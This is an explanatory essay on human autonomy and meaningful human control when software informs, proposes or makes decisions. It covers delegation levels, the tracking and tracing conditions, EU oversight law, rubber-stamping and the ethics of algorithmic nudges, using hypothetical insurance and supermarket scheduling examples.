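# Human Autonomy and Meaningful Human Control When AI Supports or Makes Decisions, at Work and in Daily Life

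## What people hand over to machines, and the terms for judging it

Software now takes part in many of people's decisions and makes some of them alone. Navigation apps choose routes, search engines and streaming services choose what users see or hear first, and a growing number of workplace programs recommend or make decisions about customers, patients and staff. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study how this affects human autonomy, a person's capacity to decide and act on their own values. They also ask when people keep meaningful human control over the outcome. People have this control when the system responds to relevant human reasons (philosophers call this tracking) and its behaviour can be traced back to a person who understands it (tracing).

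On an ordinary workday, a hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company checks a navigation app on her way to the office. It marks the ring road red, so she drives through town instead. At her desk she searches for a clause in an old policy. The search engine puts ten links on the first page, and she opens the second. A streaming service picks each song she hears that morning. Her email program drafts a reply to an angry customer, and she changes one line before sending it. After lunch the claims system recommends refusing a claim for water damage, with one button to accept the recommendation and another to change it. She has eleven more claims to close before five o'clock, and she accepts the recommendation.

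### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a machine make all or part of a decision that the person could have made. The handler did this five times, though the part she delegated varied a good deal.

| Degree | What the software does | What the person still does | In the handler's day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies facts or estimates | Finds the options, weighs them and chooses | The map marks the slow road |
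| Narrows | Selects or ranks the options | Chooses among those in view | The search engine shows ten links |
| Proposes | Puts forward one option | Accepts, changes or rejects it | The drafted email; the advice to refuse the claim |
| Acts | Chooses and carries out the choice | Steps in, or lets it run | The streaming service plays the next song |

Each decision has its own degree of delegation, even within one product. A navigation app can colour the slow roads, list three routes, highlight a single route, or switch the driver to a new one without asking. Habit also affects the degree, because a list works as a proposal for a person who always opens the top link. The person who delegates is not always the person who does the work. The handler chose her music service, but her employer chose the claims system.

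Engineers have ranked automation in this way for decades. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, traces the habit to a ten-level list that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, running from full human control to full computer autonomy. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the list by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The four degrees in the table are based on those stages, but they split the choosing stage in two because a shortlist and a single recommendation require different work from a person. The paper also observes that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", a point that recurs throughout the later research. The handler who used to assess claims, for example, now has the different job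 of checking assessments.

Shneiderman objects that the ten-level list puts human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, as if more of one meant less of the other. He draws them as two separate axes. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and also gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, believed that an automated flight-control system could not fail, left it out of the manual, and did not train pilots to switch to manual override.

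The degree of delegation describes how much of the work the machine does, but not whether anyone can stop it. That depends on override, the power to reject or change what the machine proposes or has decided. The streaming service acts without asking, but the user can undo its choice with one tap. Overriding the claims system is harder, even though it only makes proposals, because changing one takes minutes that the handler does not have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks of many steps) by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. It lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for the level at which the user merely approves, and the handler's click at ten to five may well be such an approval.

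### How much people hand over

About half of American employees use AI at work, but fewer than a third of those users do so every day. In August 2026, 53% of employees used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports, from a national tracker, that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that regular users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort.

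Outside work, some people consult chatbots about major decisions. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults in May, of whom 1,163 used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of these users, 43% had turned to the models for major decisions, and 34% said that a model had played a role in a career change, which could mean anything from supplying a fact to proposing the move. These figures understate delegation in the wide sense because they leave out ranked search results, suggested routes and queued songs, which people seldom think of as AI.

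In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do, assuming it could do the whole task. The tasks came from nine areas of life and included booking travel and coping with distress. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. They wanted full automation in 11.1% of answers about work tasks and 25.3% of those about communication. In almost a third of answers about mental health and emotional support, they rejected AI altogether.

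Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation combines several choices about who executes the task, how closely the human collaborates, who leads and who has final authority. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Their statistics support treating collaboration and automation as separate choices, since respondents who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want less of it automated, after controlling for trust and other factors. The evidence that most people insist on having the final say is weaker. Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for the human. However, the question asked how the AI should do the task, so answers that didn't mention final authority don't show whether respondents wanted to keep it.

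A third quantity is what people could hand over with current technology. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) used two language models to rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks and weighted the results by employment in 146 countries. By this estimate, AI agents could take over at least part of the task in 35.2% of the world's working time, but the whole task in only 2.5%. A human who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' scores agreed with them closely. The ratings cover only technical feasibility in October 2026, not what employers do or what the law allows. By these ratings, shared decisions are the normal case, because in nearly all of that 35.2% a person still has to do some essential step or check the work before anyone uses it.

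### Autonomy, and the feeling of it

Autonomy needs both competence and authenticity. Competence is the ability to understand the options, judge them and carry out the choice. A claims handler who never learned to assess water damage cannot exercise much autonomy over a water damage claim, however many options the software gives her. Authenticity means that a person's motives and values are their own and not the product of illegitimate influence.

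*Recommended Selves* (2026) identifies "volitional alignment" and self-understanding as two dimensions of authenticity that software can affect. Volitional alignment is roughly the fit between what people want and what they want to want. Someone may click on gossip every evening but wish they cared for it less. A recommender system, meaning software that predicts what a user will choose or value and selects or ranks options accordingly, can learn from the clicks without detecting the wish. The paper also holds that recommenders could help people towards their authentic selves, if users can control these systems and get explanations from them.

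A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. For example, the insurer could nudge its handlers by making the "accept" button large and green. This becomes an algorithmic nudge when software selects, times or adapts it for each handler using data about her. Philosophers disagree about whether such steering respects autonomy, and much of the dispute is about which influences count as illegitimate.

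Felt autonomy is a person's own report of how free they are to choose, and it can be higher or lower than their actual control. Suppose the insurer runs its claims system in two offices. In the northern office, the two buttons are the same size, nobody asks for reasons, and the handlers say they decide freely. But overnight a second program restores most of the refusals they changed. In the southern office, a handler who departs from the recommendation has to type a reason while a red banner fills the top of the screen, and the staff complain that the machine is in charge. Yet every change they make stands, and each month the company uses their reasons to revise the system's rules. A questionnaire about freedom of choice would rank the northern office higher, even though the southern handlers have more control.

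The questionnaire is still useful. IESE Insight's *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era* gives the example of Jay, a self-employed delivery driver who is formally free to choose his hours and platforms but feels like a slave to the algorithm, because fear of missing out on work makes him take jobs he would otherwise refuse. If he really does lose future jobs by refusing, his feeling is a better guide to his position than his contract is. People's reports about their own abilities need more caution. Among Rainie and Anderson's chatbot users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, while 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and only 8% said it had made it worse. Those answers may come from different people, and none of them tests critical thinking.

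### Why choice matters to people at work

Most research on felt autonomy draws on self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. The theory holds that people do well when they can satisfy three psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (2020) applies the theory to software. It describes autonomy as flexibility and control over processes and outcomes, treats it as the most important of the needs, and recommends adapting psychologists' existing tests of autonomy to measure how well recommenders respect it. Those tests that ask people about their own experience measure felt autonomy, so they have the weakness that the northern office shows.

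The theory shares some terms with the philosophers but uses them differently. Its need for competence is a need to feel effective, whereas the competence that philosophers require for autonomy is a real ability. A driver who reaches every address on time with a navigation app may feel capable but be unable to find the way home without it. Deci and Ryan also distinguish autonomy from independence, so a patient who willingly follows a doctor's advice acts autonomously in their sense. By the same reasoning, handing a decision to a machine need not reduce a person's autonomy if they endorse doing so and could do otherwise.

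Research on work design also considers choice. In the 1970s Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed the job characteristics model, which ties motivation and satisfaction to features of the work itself. In their model, using a variety of skills, completing a whole piece of work and affecting other people make a job feel meaningful. Freedom over scheduling and methods makes workers feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets them know what the result was. A 2026 review by Yukun Liu and colleagues, which IESE Insight summarises, groups the sources of meaning in digital work under autonomy, skill use, feedback and relationships. People with control over their own tasks tend to report more satisfaction and meaning. The same technology can widen or narrow that control, depending on how tightly it monitors and directs them.

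Job satisfaction is still distinct from work meaningfulness. Job satisfaction is a worker's overall evaluation of the job, including pay and conditions, while work meaningfulness is how far the worker finds the work significant and worthwhile. If the claims system let the handler go home an hour earlier on the same pay, she might be more satisfied with her job even if she found the work less meaningful.

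The work-design model also suggests where to look for harm. Software that informs a worker leaves her both the method and the decision, while software that proposes takes over much of the method, where she used her skill, and leaves her the decision only in name. IESE Insight's other example is a copywriter who once invented slogans and now spends her days checking a machine's. But a tool that takes over only the form-filling could leave more of the day for skilled work, in which case the model predicts a gain. The prediction depends on which part of the job the software takes over, and a count of AI users doesn't measure that.

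### What each kind of study can establish

To test whether the claims system reduces the handlers' autonomy, a researcher could randomly assign handlers to work with or without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the system. But such experiments are usually less realistic than studies of ordinary work. Many last an hour and use invented cases with nothing at stake, and an effect on how free people feel after an hour may fade or grow over five years.

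Surveys show how common a practice or opinion is and which answers go together. Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in the AI agent was associated with about half a point more desire for automation, on five-point scales. Trust may make people want automation, or people who want to be rid of a task may talk themselves into trusting the machine. A survey taken once cannot distinguish between these explanations. The sample also limits the finding, because all the respondents had used AI, whereas about half of American adults never use a chatbot, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

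A case study looks closely at one workplace and can uncover a mechanism that a questionnaire would miss. For example, it might find that handlers accept almost everything in the last week of the month because a supervisor counts their changes. It can show that this happens and how, but not in how many offices.

Observational studies follow behaviour, records or skills in ordinary life without assigning people to conditions. They can cover years and decisions with real consequences, so they are well suited to studying the slow loss of a skill. But people choose their own tools, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. If heavy users of navigation apps are poor at finding their way, the app may have weakened the skill, or people with a poor sense of direction may have had more reason to install it. Measuring the same people repeatedly helps to show which came first, though a third factor,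 such as a move to an unfamiliar city, can still cause both.

Researchers can also test the software directly by feeding a recommender known inputs and recording its output. Such a test can show that a "not interested" button barely changes the next day's suggestions. Researchers would have to study the users to learn whether they notice this and then stop pressing the button.

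## Meaningful human control: the theory and what it asks of a system

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But two years earlier, the defence ministry had written in a doctrine note that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, with no human authorising the shot, as long as the controlling system properly applied the laws of war. The campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). Someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, even if the weapon then picks its own targets, so a promise of human control that doesn't specify the kind of control rules out very little.

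The group therefore called for meaningful control over each individual attack. The people in charge would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. One of them would have to deliberately start the attack, and they would have to answer for the result. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. Article 36 (2015) later told British politicians that control had to be, at a minimum, more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

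Philosophy already had a name for this worry about accountability, the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. The gap opens when a machine that learns does harm that its makers could not foresee and its users could not influence. We do not normally blame people for what they could neither know nor control, so everyone involved may have a good excuse. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. The candidates for blame included the car's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed it on the road and Uber itself.

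Naming one of them in advance as the responsible person would not close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked these would be unfair and hard for courts to enforce. The two philosophers try to work out what would make a person deserve the responsibility.

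### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

Their account starts from a theory of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that people can be responsible for an action, even if it has prior causes, as long as they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process by which a person decides respond to reasons, so that she can recognise strong reasons for or against an act and follow them in a wide enough range of situations. An agoraphobe who sees someone collapse in the street and knows she should help, but cannot leave the house, fails this test. The process must also be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the outcome, because she chose to rely on it, whereas a victim of brainwashing did not choose the process behind her decisions.

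Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process beyond one person's mind. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone, its operators, its software and the rules for its use all belong to the process that leads to the attack. In their account of this larger process, responsiveness to reasons becomes "tracking" and ownership becomes "tracing". On Fischer and Ravizza's view, responsibility can survive when part of a decision is handed to a machine, provided that the larger process still responds to the right reasons and still belongs to someone. If responsibility instead required a special human power to act free of prior causes, handing over any part of the decision might destroy it.

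The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many people, devices and layers of software come between a person and the final effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this precise sense of "responsive" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. They illustrate the idea with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. It classified its pictures correctly because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

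The same thing can happen with a staff rota. Every Thursday, scheduling software at a hypothetical supermarket forecasts next week's sales and proposes shifts for forty employees at the lowest wage cost. The manager can approve the rota or change it. Dana, a cashier, looks after her father on Tuesday evenings, and the manager agreed long ago to keep her off the late shift that day. To track this reason, the store's system has to pass two tests:

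- If Dana had to look after her father on Tuesday evening, the system would keep her off that shift.
- If she no longer had to, the system would stop treating the evening as blocked.

For months the rota leaves Dana free on Tuesdays because Tuesdays are quiet. Then the store runs a Tuesday promotion and the software puts her on the till. The software never tracked her reason for wanting Tuesdays off, and the months of free Tuesdays were not evidence that it did. But the relevant system includes the manager, and if she notices this clash and would notice similar ones, the store as a whole tracks Dana's reason even though the software does not.

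Tracing requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a proper moral and technical understanding in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. The understanding may come earlier than the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do his duty, and its designers should make that check possible.

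Both kinds of understanding must belong to the same person. Suppose the engineers who built the scheduling software know that it ignores informal agreements, but assume that store managers deal with those. The manager knows that she is responsible for the rota, but believes that the software has the agreements on file. Together they know everything the store needed to know, but none of them satisfies the tracing condition.

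### Why a veto is neither enough nor always necessary

A person can have the means to intervene in a system and still lack control over it. She may have too little information or time to judge when to intervene. She may be able to influence one part of the process when the morally important choice is made in another. For example, the supermarket manager can swap any two employees on the rota but has no say in the cost target that makes the software cut every shift to the minimum. Someone may also have the information and the power but misjudge what the machine can do.

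Conversely, a system can be under meaningful control even when nobody is standing by to stop it. The legal scholar Roorda argues that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures can control an autonomous weapon without being involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough. The idea is easier to accept in a civilian case. If the store and its staff agree that nobody who closes at eleven at night will open at six the next morning, and the software cannot produce a rota that breaks this rule, nobody needs to check each week that the rule has been followed.

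*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts the Delft theory with classic engineering, which measures control by the causal link between controller and machine. In the Delft theory, control depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons. The power to override the machine can help, because a person can supply reasons that the software lacks, but only if she is able to use that power.

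### Four properties of a system under control

Engineers cannot build a system from the tracking and tracing conditions alone, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that a system needs to meet them. The thirteen researchers, including van den Hoven, came from engineering, philosophy and design, and drew up the list by brainstorming what the two conditions would require. They illustrated the proposal with self-driving cars and automated job interviews but did not test it experimentally. Staff scheduling raises the same problems on a smaller scale. It is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, direct, monitor or evaluate work.

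The system needs an explicit moral operational design domain. Car makers specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which automated driving works. The moral version adds where the system ought to operate and which values it has to respect there. For the rota, the domain might be ordinary weeks in one store, with eleven hours' rest between shifts, agreed absences honoured and late shifts shared fairly. The system fails this requirement if nobody writes down the agreement with Dana, or if the contract says "fairly" but the software has no measure of fairness. It can also fail later, if head office starts using records of refused shifts to choose people for redundancy.

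People and software also need compatible representations of the task, of who does what and of each other's limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a driver who believes that the car has control while the car's software operates as if the driver has it. In the supermarket, the word "available" can cause similar confusion. An employee ticks Sunday, meaning that she would come in if somebody fell ill. The software treats Sunday as an ordinary working day, and the manager assumes from the finished rota that she wanted the hours.

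Responsibility has to match ability and authority. The paper takes this rule, written as responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability, from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues. The manager has the authority, because no rota goes out without her approval. But with forty employees on five shifts each, she has 200 assignments to check, and if she has ten minutes, she can spend three seconds on each. The software does not show her why it moved Dana, and head office marks her down when wages exceed the forecast. She is responsible for mistakes she has little ability to prevent. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see the same failure in a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations.

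Finally, explicit links have to connect what the machine does to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they answer for what the software does with it. This requirement isn't met if the regional director who tightened the cost target thought of it only as a line in a budget. An investigator should also be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it. For Dana's Tuesday shift, those are the promotion, the cost target, the engineers' decision to leave out informal agreements and the manager's approval. The investigator can't trace them if the log contains only the manager's name and a time. Both requirements become harder to meet as more people and programs contribute to each result.

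Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each of the four properties as necessary and as a matter of degree. A system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. The list is therefore more useful for finding faults in a system than for certifying that it is sound.

### Objections and replies

The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count. The supermarket's owners want low wage costs, its customers want short queues, and Dana wants her Tuesday evenings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and they accept the uncomfortable result that a crime can be under meaningful human control. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly culpable, so the attack meets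 their conditions. A scheduler that squeezes the staff exactly as head office intended would meet them too.

They reply that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Deciding which reasons are relevant takes a separate moral or political judgement, such as the one a society makes when it writes its traffic laws. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but it means that two inspectors could agree on every fact about the scheduling software and still reach opposite verdicts, because one considered the owners' reasons and the other considered the employees'. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system is under meaningful human control unless they are told whose reasons the system tracks.

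Kozlovski raises a further difficulty, which remains even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons. Suppose two employees both want Christmas Eve off. One has small children, and the other has worked the last three Christmas Eves. Perhaps neither claim is stronger, but they may not be exactly equal either, since a small extra reason on one side would not obviously settle the matter. The software will still score both claims and pick the higher one, which makes the choice more precise than the reasons allow. One remedy Kozlovski suggests for further research is to detect such cases and refer them to a person. That looks workable for a few holiday shifts, but if hard choices are as common as he believes, software that referred all of them would be of little use.

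Critics also complain that the concept is vague. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A more recent review, *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, found no consistent set of conditions in the literature it reviewed, though 17 of the records mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, conclude that the term still has no universally accepted definition. Defenders answer that a concept meant for cars, hospitals and weapons has to leave the details to each field. This is reasonable for a design guide, but in a law it would leave companies guessing how much control is enough, a question that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves leave open.

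Another objection is that it may not be enough for one person to understand the system. Under a literal reading of tracing, an engineer at the software company who understands the scheduler perfectly and accepts the blame could satisfy the condition without ever having heard of Dana. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues go further and expect moral understanding from everyone whose decisions about design, deployment or use have moral implications. This stricter version is a better answer to the objection, but it requires far more training and record-keeping.

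The engineer's case also shows that designers can control a system without its users controlling it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow a system to disregard its operator's reasons at times, if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or others. This makes sense for a car that refuses to speed, but it also means that a system can be under meaningful human control while the person using it has little autonomy. For example, head office may have excellent control over a rota that leaves the manager and the staff almost nothing to decide.

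Users may not notice how well a system tracks their reasons. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 testers of Tesla's driving software for remarks about safety and trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It had not in all 37 remarks about feeling unsafe, and in 13 of the 54 about feeling safe. Some of the drivers in those 13 cases felt safe because they could take over quickly, and others assumed that the car knew better. These cases suggest that feeling safe is a poor test of tracking, although the researchers inferred both from the same remarks, so the two measures are not independent, and volunteers for a test programme may be unusually forgiving.

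### Does a feed that follows impulses track reasons?

A recommender system that learns from clicks responds closely to the user's mental states. This counts as tracking only if a momentary impulse is a relevant reason. Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives reason for caution, because under it people are not responsible for behaviour that follows a phobia or an addiction regardless of the reasons they recognise. A feed that amplified such urges would respond to the user's mental states but not to her reasons.

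Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered a more exact rule, which Kozlovski discusses. They order reasons from proximal ones, such as wanting to steer now, to distal ones, such as wanting to get home safely. A system should act on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her self-driving car because she feels like driving, and the car takes back control when she fails to slow for an obstruction.

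Suppose the reluctant gossip reader from earlier resolves tonight to read less gossip but keeps clicking on it out of habit. If the feed depends on clicks alone, her resolution does not change what it shows her. On evenings when her impulses and plans agree, she gets what she wants from the feed, much as Dana got her evenings off because Tuesdays were quiet. But the feed still fails the tracking condition with respect to her considered reasons. It may track the reasons of a company that wants more clicks, and so be under that company's control.

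A feed need not always put long-term plans first. Someone who planned an early night may sensibly decide to watch one more episode. Kozlovski gives the example of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. A feed could avoid some of this difficulty by letting people state and revise their plans, instead of guessing which of their desires is the real one.

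### What the law requires

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public over how much decision-making people should hand to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, believed humanity would cede decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

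A weekly rota is a task in Amodei's sense, though it also determines when forty people can see their families. European law instead distinguishes decisions mostly by how they affect the individual. Three sets of rules require human oversight of such decisions, and separate rules for online platforms cover recommender feeds.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
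| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | From 2 December 2027 for employment systems |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects | A general ban with exceptions; under the contract and consent exceptions, people can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | Since May 2018 |
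| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Decisions that automated systems take or support at digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps | Trained overseers with authority to override; a human decision before an account is closed; an explanation and human review on request | Member states had to adopt national rules by 2 December 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for employment systems would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published in July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for a group of high-risk uses, and SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists employment among them. Scheduling software falls into this group if it allocates tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, for instance by giving the busiest shifts to the fastest cashiers.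 A tool that only matches forecasts to stated availability may fall outside it.

Article 14 comes close to requiring two of the four properties. An overseer who understands the system's limits has part of a compatible representation, and one who can reverse its output has some of the ability that responsibility requires. Article 26 also requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act partly settles whose reasons count, because it directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Dana's Tuesday evenings may matter a great deal to her, but they don't clearly fall under any of these. Under the theory, her arrangement would count as a relevant reason as soon as the store had agreed to it.

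The GDPR's protection, by contrast, depends on how much of the decision the machine makes. Article 22 would apply if the software published the rota by itself and the effect on Dana was significant enough. If a manager approves each rota, the store can argue that a human made the decision.

### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's output without really assessing it. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the result "quasi-automation", because the machine in effect makes the decision. He describes border police who search the passengers that an algorithm selects. In theory the officers may ignore its selections, but in practice they follow them, partly because their superiors use the searches to test the algorithm. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while the algorithm's developers are not. Companies can use a person in this position to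 avoid the rules on automated decisions and to take the blame for them.

The person who approves a decision may be sincere. Kozlovski recounts a hypothetical case from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant called April because accredited software advised it. He has good reason to trust the software, but it is biased against Black women. Although Herbert formally makes the decision, he does not know that it is discriminatory, he cannot explain why the software ranked April low, and the rejection reveals nothing about his own values. His approval therefore leaves the responsibility gap open and makes it harder to see.

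In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Platform Work Directive largely avoids the question of how much the human contributed, because it covers even decisions that software only supports. But it protects only people who work through platforms, so it would not help a supermarket cashier.

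Even the broader rules are easier to check on paper than in practice. An inspector can confirm that the supermarket manager has had training and that the "change" button works, but would find it harder to show that three seconds per shift is too little, or that she approves everything because head office penalises overspending. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* cites the same pressures in warfare, where operators have little time, incomplete information and a tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

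Wagner suggests seven signs for recognising quasi-automation: the time a person has for each decision, their qualifications, their liability, the support they receive, how far they must adapt to the system, their access to information, and their authority to change the outcome. He adds that people with real authority should use it regularly, and that someone who almost always agrees with the machine probably has too little. But frequent agreement can mislead, because a careful manager would seldom change a very good rota. Requiring a set number of changes would only encourage pointless ones. Putting known mistakes into the rota and counting how many she corrects would be more informative. Researchers use this method to test whether people catch a machine's errors.

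## When a nudge or recommendation undermines autonomy: the arguments

A booking website can leave a traveller free to choose any of its 400 hotels and still steer them to one that pays the site a high commission. The modern debate about this kind of steering began with *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended some forms of it. They called the way options are presented to people "choice architecture". A canteen, for example, has to put some dish at eye level, and customers will take that dish more often than the others. Thaler and Sunstein argued that since no arrangement is neutral, the canteen may as well choose one that makes its customers better off "as judged by themselves".

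Thaler and Sunstein argued that nudges leave people free because a nudge removes no options and, by their definition, must take little effort or money to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning chips is not. They called this approach libertarian paternalism, paternalist because it aims at people's own good and libertarian because people can decline.

The point about neutrality doesn't justify every arrangement. The canteen must put something at eye level, but it doesn't have to choose the dish with the highest profit margin, or try forty arrangements to find the most profitable one. The argument also applies only to choices a designer can't avoid, such as the order of a list or the starting value in a form, and not to optional nudges such as reminders.

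### A default, a ranking and a reminder

Critics object that nudges work through habits and biases instead of reasons, and so bypass the capacity to reason that makes people autonomous. They also object that the influence is often hidden, so people believe that choices someone else induced are their own. Ruehle (2023), in *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace*, applies these objections to employers and adds one from the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who held that the calculated shaping of choices "imposes the will of one agent on another".

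An office printer may be set to print in black and white unless the user selects colour. This default works mainly because people don't bother to change it, so it does bypass reasoning. But anyone can see the setting, and the employer has a legitimate interest in how its ink is used. Ruehle counts this default among the uncontroversial nudges. The stakes are also low, and Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, hold that interference matters less in trivial affairs, borrowing Charles Taylor's contrast between limits on religious freedom and having to stop at a red light. A default that signed staff up for weekend shifts unless they objected would work through the same inertia but be much harder to defend. Announcing it would let staff complain, but would not remove its influence, because defaults still work on people who know about them.

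The hotel list is a harder case. Nobody can compare 400 hotels, so the traveller needs a shortcut, and a ranking by the price and location she asked for does roughly what she would have done with more time. If the site quietly moves up the hotels that pay it more, she can't tell from the list. She still assumes that the top results suit her best, but the ranking now serves the site's interests. The objection about bypassing reason is persuasive here mainly because the site hides its influence.

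Ruehle's example of a reminder is a message to a ride-hailing driver who has just closed the app to go home to his family. It tells him that two more rides would match last week's earnings. The message may be true, it gives him a reason to continue, and he can dismiss it with a tap. It is suspect because it arrives just after he has decided to stop and serves a company that wants cars on the road. If he had asked on Monday for a warning whenever he was about to miss his target, the same message would serve his own plan.

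The objection that nudges bypass reason applies only to some nudges, because others encourage reasoning. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a hypothetical prompt that stops someone about to share an upsetting news story and asks whether they trust it enough to endorse it. The philosopher Neil Levy calls such prompts "nudges to reason". Sunstein replies to his critics that some nudges promote autonomy by making choices better informed.

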